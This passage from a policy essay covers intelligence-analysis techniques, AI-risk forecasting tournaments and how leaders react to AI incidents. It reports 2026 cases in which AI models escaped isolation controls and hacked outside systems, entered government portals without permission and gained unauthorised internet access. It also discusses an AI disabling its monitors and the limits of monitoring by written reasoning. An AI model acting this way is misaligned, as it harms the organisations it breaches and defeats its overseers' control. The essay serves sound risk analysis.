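The missing logs fit every explanation, so they don't help choose between them. Heuer holds that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Here that is loss of control. The pluses count for much less, because almost any reasonable explanation has a long list of evidence that fits it.

The percentages lead to a different conclusion. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, the laboratory thinks 95% of such gaps come from errors, 4% from sabotage and 1% from loss of control. Multiplying each starting figure by the percentages in its column, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives about 96% for error, 0.5% for sabotage and 3.4% for loss of control, assuming the items of evidence are independent. The count of minuses went wrong because it ignored the starting figures and the engineer's change to the software, which supports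 error but doesn't count against the other explanations.

The exercise was still useful. An official who began by thinking sabotage four times as likely as loss of control should now think sabotage roughly seven times less likely than loss of control, and a 3.4% chance that an AI is disabling its monitors is worth acting on. Without the row on the timing of the gap, that chance falls to about 0.3%, so the laboratory should check the timing before alarming anyone. It should also remember that a good hacker or a capable AI might have erased a login record.

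Heuer calls the count a rough ranking and says the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. The matrix helps with the discount problem mainly in the first step, when loss of control gets its own column, and in the third, when it is tested against the same evidence as the rival. Even a perfect matrix corrects only probabilities, so a leader who accepts all three figures can still give a domestic disaster half the weight of a foreign one.

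### Does the matrix improve judgment?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. A random half took a half-day course in the method and had to use it, while the rest could work however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, based on 12 facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job. They knew how common each trait was in each tribe and how large the tribes were. The right answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46%.

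| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Rated two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

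(The totals differ because some analysts did not give usable answers.) The method made analysts more thorough but not more accurate. It also distracted them from the sizes of the tribes, which correspond to the laboratory's starting figures for error and sabotage.

The analysts also gave probabilities, and both groups did badly. Each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% in the group using the method and 154% in the other. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points. Analysts using the method were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this skill was linked to greater accuracy only in the group without the method.

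Five of the 25 analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is arguably wiser. The trial therefore shows the effect of half a day's training, about as much as a busy official would ever get, rather than what a devoted user might achieve.

Defenders of the method can object that real intelligence problems are much messier. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to work on a harder one. But the method could still help on harder problems, because its first step is meant to bring neglected explanations onto the list, and the experiment's question already listed all four tribes. The analysts also had no reason to prefer one tribe, whereas an official may badly want the culprit to be foreign.

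Other trials give the method little more support. In a study of only 24 people, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, among people without experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who showed less bias to begin with. Whitesmith (2019) found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real work, and again found no advantage for the method. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) examined the layout of the matrix and also questioned the common view that analysts are prone to confirmation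 bias.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) give two reasons why structured techniques may not improve judgment. Most biases have an opposite, so a technique meant to reduce overconfidence can make a cautious analyst underconfident. Similarly, someone already alarmed about AI would need the opposite correction from someone complacent. The techniques also break one judgment into many smaller ones, each of which people make inconsistently.

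Two analysts can agree about the evidence and still reach different conclusions from the matrix. Suppose they score evidence against an explanation as −1 or −2, and agree that five findings count mildly against sabotage while three count more heavily against loss of control. The first analyst scores each of the three as −2, gets −5 for sabotage and −6 for loss of control, and suspects the rival because sabotage has the less negative total. The second reserves −2 for near-proof and scores each of the three as −1, gets −5 and −3, and suspects the AI.

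### Why simple arithmetic did better

Two corrections that researchers applied to the tribe estimates afterwards helped much more than the matrix. The first made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the researchers took 5 points off each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. The second averaged the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points. Averaging groups of three gave most of that benefit.

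The corrections worked because they addressed the errors the analysts were making. Nearly every analyst's figures added up to too much, and rescaling removes that shared error. Analysts also erred in different directions on particular tribes, and averaging cancels some of those errors. The matrix does neither, and its scoring adds new inconsistencies.

But the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have missed by 13.5 points, slightly better than the typical analyst after rescaling. Averaging also made random numbers more accurate, by pulling them towards 25%. However, it improved the ranking of the tribes only when the numbers came from analysts, so the analysts did know something that averaging brought out.

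When an analyst's probabilities add up to more than 100%, the method used to correct them matters for a small risk of catastrophe. Suppose an analyst gives 90% to error, 15% to sabotage and 5% to loss of control, a total of 110%. Subtracting the same amount from each leaves loss of control at 1.7%, while dividing each by the total leaves it at 4.5%. Averaging different people's estimates cannot remove a bias they all share. If a whole department underestimates the danger from its own laboratories, its average will be too low.

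American intelligence agencies have run an internal prediction market, which combines many analysts' forecasts. A 2018 study found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argues that the evidence does not yet show this.

### Imagining failure, and blaming someone else

Premortems reduce confidence. In an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010), which *The premortem* summarises, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Their confidence then recovered most after they had thought of solutions. They may have improved the plan, or only felt that they had.

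An Atlantic Council article by former defence officials calls the technique useful but little known in national security. Miller, one of the writers, learned it from Paul van Riper, the general who sank the American fleet in the Millennium Challenge wargame. Miller's team used it on about two dozen military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007. He recalls that the sponsors learned something new every time, but doesn't say how often they changed a plan as a result.

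Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a side effect that bears directly on the discount. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success. But they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

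A minister asked to imagine an AI catastrophe might blame foreign hackers, and come away less confident in the country's own AI program but more worried about a rival country. Facilitators could guard against this by asking first for causes inside the program and only then allowing foreign ones. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Devil's advocacy can also backfire. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites academic studies in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. After listening politely to an appointed critic, a group may feel it has dealt with the criticism.

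### Team B

The most famous use of competing teams made a rival look more dangerous. In the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to the American president believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence as his own analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims, the one people usually mean by "Team B". Its report acknowledged that the organisers had chosen members known for "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat".

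The panel concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The criticism of the CIA was fair to raise, but several of the panel's claims about weapons were badly wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number it had. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines that did not rely on sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

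That reasoning takes a sound rule too far. Heuer warns analysts not to reject an explanation merely because they have no evidence for it, since a skilled deceiver would leave none. Under this rule, analysts would keep considering the possibility of a secret submarine detector, or of an AI that hides its intentions. But the rule doesn't make either possibility likely, and a panel that treats missing evidence as a reason for suspicion can never be reassured.

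The CIA's official estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones, though people involved disagree about how much Team B contributed. A Senate committee later criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. In 2005, the commission that investigated the failure over Iraqi weapons similarly called for groups that take contrarian positions, "not just ones that take a harder line" (quoted by the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies).

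A Team B on AI made up of experts on the Chinese threat could raise a leader's estimate of the chance that China wins, and so strengthen the case for racing, without anyone examining the home program. A panel made up entirely of people who expect an AI takeover would be biased in the opposite direction. In a fairer exercise, both teams would assess both the Chinese threat and the risks of the home program, members would argue against their usual position for part of the time, and a jury with no stake in the result would question them.

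### Training people to notice a danger they have made

Training people has a better record than prescribing a procedure. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people either play a video game about bias for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The game scored players on biases such as confirmation bias, explained their mistakes and let them practise. It reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, compared with about 19% at both times for the video. Dhami and colleagues list this kind of training among the better-tested alternatives to the matrix. In a forecasting project, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016, *Developing expert political judgment*) found that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate.

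These tests resembled the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training had an effect when nobody had mentioned bias, using a business case based on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The discussion focused on earlier flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Including the flights without damage would have revealed one. All four launches at 63°F or below had seal trouble, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The shuttle launched in far colder weather and broke apart 73 seconds later.

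The 290 participants were graduate students in three professional programs. Depending on their class schedules, some played the bias game before working on the case and others played it afterwards. Those who played it first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which fitted the first impression the case gave. Their written answers suggested that they had looked harder for evidence against that solution.

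This decision is the closest to own-program risk of any measured in this literature, because the danger lies in the decision-makers' own machine and holding back has a downside. It differs in that no rival gains from a delay and the students' careers were not at stake. The schedule, rather than random assignment, also determined who trained first, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

Because caution was the right answer in the case, training that simply made people more nervous would have produced the same result, although the written answers suggest better reasoning. A second case, in which the machine seems dangerous at first but the full record shows it is safe, could distinguish the two explanations. If trained students went ahead more often than untrained ones, the training would have corrected their judgment in both directions.

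### Analysts advise, leaders decide

Artner and colleagues found that none of the intelligence agencies they asked routinely measured how structured analytic techniques affected the quality of analysis. They read 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 and found clear use of the techniques in six. Those six considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. But the reviewers knew which papers had used the techniques, and they did not check whether the papers' forecasts came true.

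One of the six papers was a key assumptions check on a high-priority topic. The reviewers admired it but thought it would suit specialists planning for several outcomes better than a senior reader who wanted a single forecast. A president may therefore be unlikely to read the format that best exposes hidden assumptions.

Leaders also have reasons to resist the findings. The CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations* tells analysts to expect criticism from policymakers, especially when an assessment complicates their agenda. Artner and colleagues note that some readers care at least as much about whether an analysis helps them in political disputes as about its quality. Officials can also keep a correct matrix from reaching a leader, just as officials left the intelligence panel's doubts about bombing out of their briefing to President Johnson in 1964.

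The simplest remedy is for leaders to do the procedure themselves. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies reports that involving policymakers is the most effective way to convey the results of another technique, which explores several possible futures. A head of government could spend half an hour on a premortem, or write down the premises behind a decision to race before advisers supply them. None of the trials described here tested leaders in office or concerned AI.

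Analysts also need evidence to fill in the matrix. Intelligence agencies collect information on foreign laboratories, but a government often depends on the developer for what it knows about its own country's AI, as officials in the European exercises complained. In the example of the missing logs, the laboratory holds the records of the logins, the engineer's change and the retraining schedule, and government analysts could not complete a single row without access to them.

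## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Even analysts who could read every log in an AI laboratory would disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, because logs record only what an AI has done so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, has tried two ways to narrow such disagreements. In a persuasion tournament, forecasters and specialists state probabilities, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. In an adversarial collaboration, two opposing camps work together to find the questions that divide them, preferably ones that events will soon answer. Both methods give participants far more time to think than a briefing does.

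### The persuasion tournament

The Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants: 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political questions that resolved within two years. Everyone forecast privately first and then argued online in teams.

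It's hard to reward accuracy about the year 2100. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director explains how the tournament dealt with this. The Institute set money aside to pay for accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For the distant questions, it also offered rewards for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. Teammates voted on the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

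The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. These figures date from the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI experts initially put the probability of extinction at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' view. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarizes the result as "Few minds were changed". Some of the change may not be due to persuasion, because AI was in the news and 51%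 of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he suspects that the people who left would not have moved much.

In one argument that Karger read, an expert relied on an estimate from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further. Some participants blamed the format, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) instead suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about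 the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes another attempt by the Institute in April and May 2023, with a smaller group and more guidance. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They matched the sceptics with 11 people expected to put the risk above 10%, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise the other's view before looking for questions to test it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

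They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table shows their medians beside those from the tournament.

| Forecast for 2100 | Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI (2022 tournament) | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI (2023 collaboration) | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
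| | Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now gave a higher probability to an AI takeover that left people alive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

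The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

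0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%, so *x* ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics therefore expected a tenfold rise in one case out of a hundred, and almost no change in the other 99. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Karger adds that people may misjudge how they would react, and that several surprises at once could move them more than any single one.

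The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps but would respond to a demonstration. This is some support for showing officials red-team findings instead of reasoning with them about superintelligence. The findings would have to demonstrate the risk in question, though, since a chatbot's recipe for anthrax doesn't show that a model can evade shutdown. Each camp also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. British MPs seem to have behaved that way when they signed ControlAI's statement after colleagues they trusted did.

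Both camps thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about how fast the world would change afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, while the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Neither assumption is really about AI, so a briefing on AI is unlikely to change either.

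### What this implies for briefing a leader

A typical sceptic spent more than a hundred times as long on AI risk as a British MP does in a 45-minute ControlAI meeting, yet the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. If leaders are like these sceptics, a short briefing will hardly change their estimates.

Leaders, however, usually start with weaker views than the Institute's participants did. The Institute picked people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already spent months defending low forecasts in the tournament. Most ministers are more like the newcomers at the Harvard book event, who raised their estimates while the self-described experts did not.

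But people with weak views can also change their minds for bad reasons. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, although nobody had told them anything new about AI. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. An official whose estimate is this unstable may be easily alarmed by one visitor and reassured by the next. Leaders may also have much firmer views about the rival than about AI, in which case a briefing would change only their view of AI.

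Scholars who collaborate with their opponents on research report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI camps had only arguments and forecasts. The scholars were also judging their own open-mindedness, so the 34% may be too high.

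Karger suggests that people who disagree about the risk might still agree about what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justifies the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". That is reasonable for cheap precautions such as independent testing, but not for the decision to race. Suppose that racing makes a rival's win 5 percentage points less likely, that a catastrophe and a rival's win would do equal harm, and that racing accounts for all of the 0.12% risk that the sceptics estimate. The break-even value is then 5 / 0.12, about 42, so even a leader with no discount should race. If racing instead accounts for half of the concerned group's 20% estimate, the break-even value is 5 / 10 = 0.5, and the same leader should slow down. Most of the dispute over racing is about which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

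### Forecasters as a standard of correctness

An evaluator needs a benchmark to judge whether a wargame or briefing has corrected a leader's estimate. Superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress, though their accuracy on other questions makes them seem a natural choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

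| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The writer Benjamin Todd found the same bias when he checked 18 months of later forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he had predicted a top score of 32% by the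 end of the year on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and models reached 94% by September.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings from heads of AI laboratories that superintelligence was imminent. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI progress, so the panel may also have underestimated it.

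The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the experts overestimated progress in green technology. They forecast that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect faster change in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, much as averaging did for the British intelligence analysts.

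None of this shows that forecasts of catastrophe are too low. Someone can underestimate how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates, but that is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

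Misjudging AI progress can still affect an estimate of catastrophic risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a forecaster accepted these figures, treated slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and gave rapid progress a 30% chance, their overall estimate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. If recent results led them to raise the 30% to 80%, the estimate would be 8.4%. Evidence about progress alone could not raise it above 10%, because that would require a different view of how likely rapid progress is to lead to catastrophe.

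Nobody can check that view yet. The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress, so if 2030 passes safely, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.01% will look equally good. Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public said 35%. The difference between the 12% from 2022 and the newer 10% doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the newer question assumed rapid progress and went to a different panel.

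The true risk may also lie outside the range of the forecasts. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to join the tournament because they didn't think the risks were real, while the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to take part. He recommends working through a decision with each group's figure, say 0.3% and 3%, which a leader could do in an afternoon, and being wary if the answer changes.

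Forecasters could help more if researchers asked about the choice a leader faces. The tournament's figures cover AI from any country, but modeling that choice requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing. The panel could separately estimate the chance that an American system and a Chinese system would cause a catastrophe, first if the United States races and then if it slows down. The ninth round already asks experts to compare two futures in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes repeating a question from 2025, so the Institute could also track how the answers change. An evaluator could then see whether a leader's estimate had moved in the same direction as the experts', though not whether the experts were right.

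## Whether real incidents move leaders more than exercises and briefings do

Leaders will not learn for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was right, but smaller failures give them feedback sooner. In 2026 AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, and a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Leaders could not dismiss these events as a game designer's inventions, but the events may not have made them more careful, because accidents that end well often reassure people.

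### Warning or reassurance

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had participants rate a project manager whose decisions led a simulated mission to failure, success or a near miss. Participants tended to judge the near miss as a success. They then asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to choose between a safer and a riskier course. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often.

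Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating calculated risk from felt risk. People who hear of a near miss feel safer, even when the calculated probability of failure is the same. This closely resembles the way leaders discount the risk of their own programs. The leaders of a laboratory that has survived several accidents might therefore discount the danger more than they did before the first one.

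Some near misses have the opposite effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a homeowner whose house survived a storm undamaged might stay for the next one, but might leave if a tree had fallen where the car is usually parked.

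An official can judge which reaction is right by splitting the yearly risk into the chance that an AI escapes and the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe. Suppose the official starts with 10% for the first, as if they had seen one escape in ten years, and 50% for the second, as if they had seen one catastrophe in two escapes. The table shows how further experience should change these estimates.

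| Experience | An escape in a given year | An escape ends in catastrophe | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5.0% |
| One more year, no escape | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 | 4.5% |
| One more year, one harmless escape | 2 in 11 | 1 in 3 | 6.1% |
| Ten more years, a harmless escape in each | 11 in 20 | 1 in 12 | 4.6% |

An official who counts a harmless escape as "nothing happened" moves to an estimate of 4.5% when the evidence supports 6.1%. Growing more alarmed with every harmless escape is also a mistake, since ten in a row should be mildly reassuring. But they are reassuring only if the AI stays much the same, because a harmless escape by this year's model is weak evidence of what a far more capable one would do after escaping.

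### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, in which a model hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration error.

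The companies could still stop their models, so these incidents were not a full loss of control. Sceptics can also say that a model trying to finish a hacking test was never close to causing a catastrophe. That objection affects the second probability in the table more than the first, since the models did get out.

OpenAI responded within days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared them one at a time. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to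 frontier research".

OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It does not mention a wargame or an outside briefing. But the second reason is a test result measured against a threshold the company had set in advance, so the incident alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

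The incident also seems to have corrected a mistake about where the danger lay. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it covers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they must now pause the run. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) points out that this does not always reveal the model's actual goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company trains its models in ways meant to limit this problem.

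The new safeguards did not prevent a second episode. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

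OpenAI may also have wanted to look careful. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. But the September pause had begun more than a week before the meeting and followed a specific failure, so the failure is the more likely trigger.

Neither pause shows that OpenAI's leaders had stopped discounting own-program risk, because a short pause has a low break-even value in the model of the choice. Suppose an eleven-day pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance that a rival wins by 0.02 points, and the two harms are equally bad. The break-even value is then 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, so a leader who gives a catastrophe from their own program only a quarter of its proper weight would still pause. A pause long enough to let a competitor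 overtake OpenAI would be much stronger evidence.

The pause did lead to new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. While training was still stopped, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described full safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough) as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI wrote the new rules for itself and can relax them if a competitor gets too close.

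### What governments did

Governments responded more slowly, and sometimes did not know an incident had happened. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, so the breach could not have influenced any minister for three months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Other incidents also came to light late. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

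Australia's reaction is weak evidence about the discount, because the AI belonged to a foreign company and restricting it would not slow an Australian national champion. Officials in RAND's European exercises found it much harder to act against a developer their own government had backed.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government's published account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reports his warning that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. That warning is a forecast, which a briefing might convey, rather than a lesson from a particular accident. ControlAI's briefings had reached Parliament, but in September the government rejected a request from MPs and peers to ban superintelligence. Burnham may have changed his mind since then, or he may have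 chosen wording that committed him to less than a ban.

Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, though a parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September (Business Quarter, 2026). On the same day as his speech, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

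In the United States, incidents affected the timing of legislation. On 23 July, soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, House members unveiled a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. House members had also played CSIS's Taiwan game two days earlier, but it contained no runaway American AI, so the incident better explains the bill. Still, legislators rarely write a bill in a few days, so the sponsors had probably been considering something like it already.

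Senator Bernie Sanders was also worried before the summer's incidents, and had held a discussion of the danger on Capitol Hill in the spring. The incidents gave him a better moment to propose a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which he did in September.

Three other proposals were before Congress by early December, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements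 and supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments.

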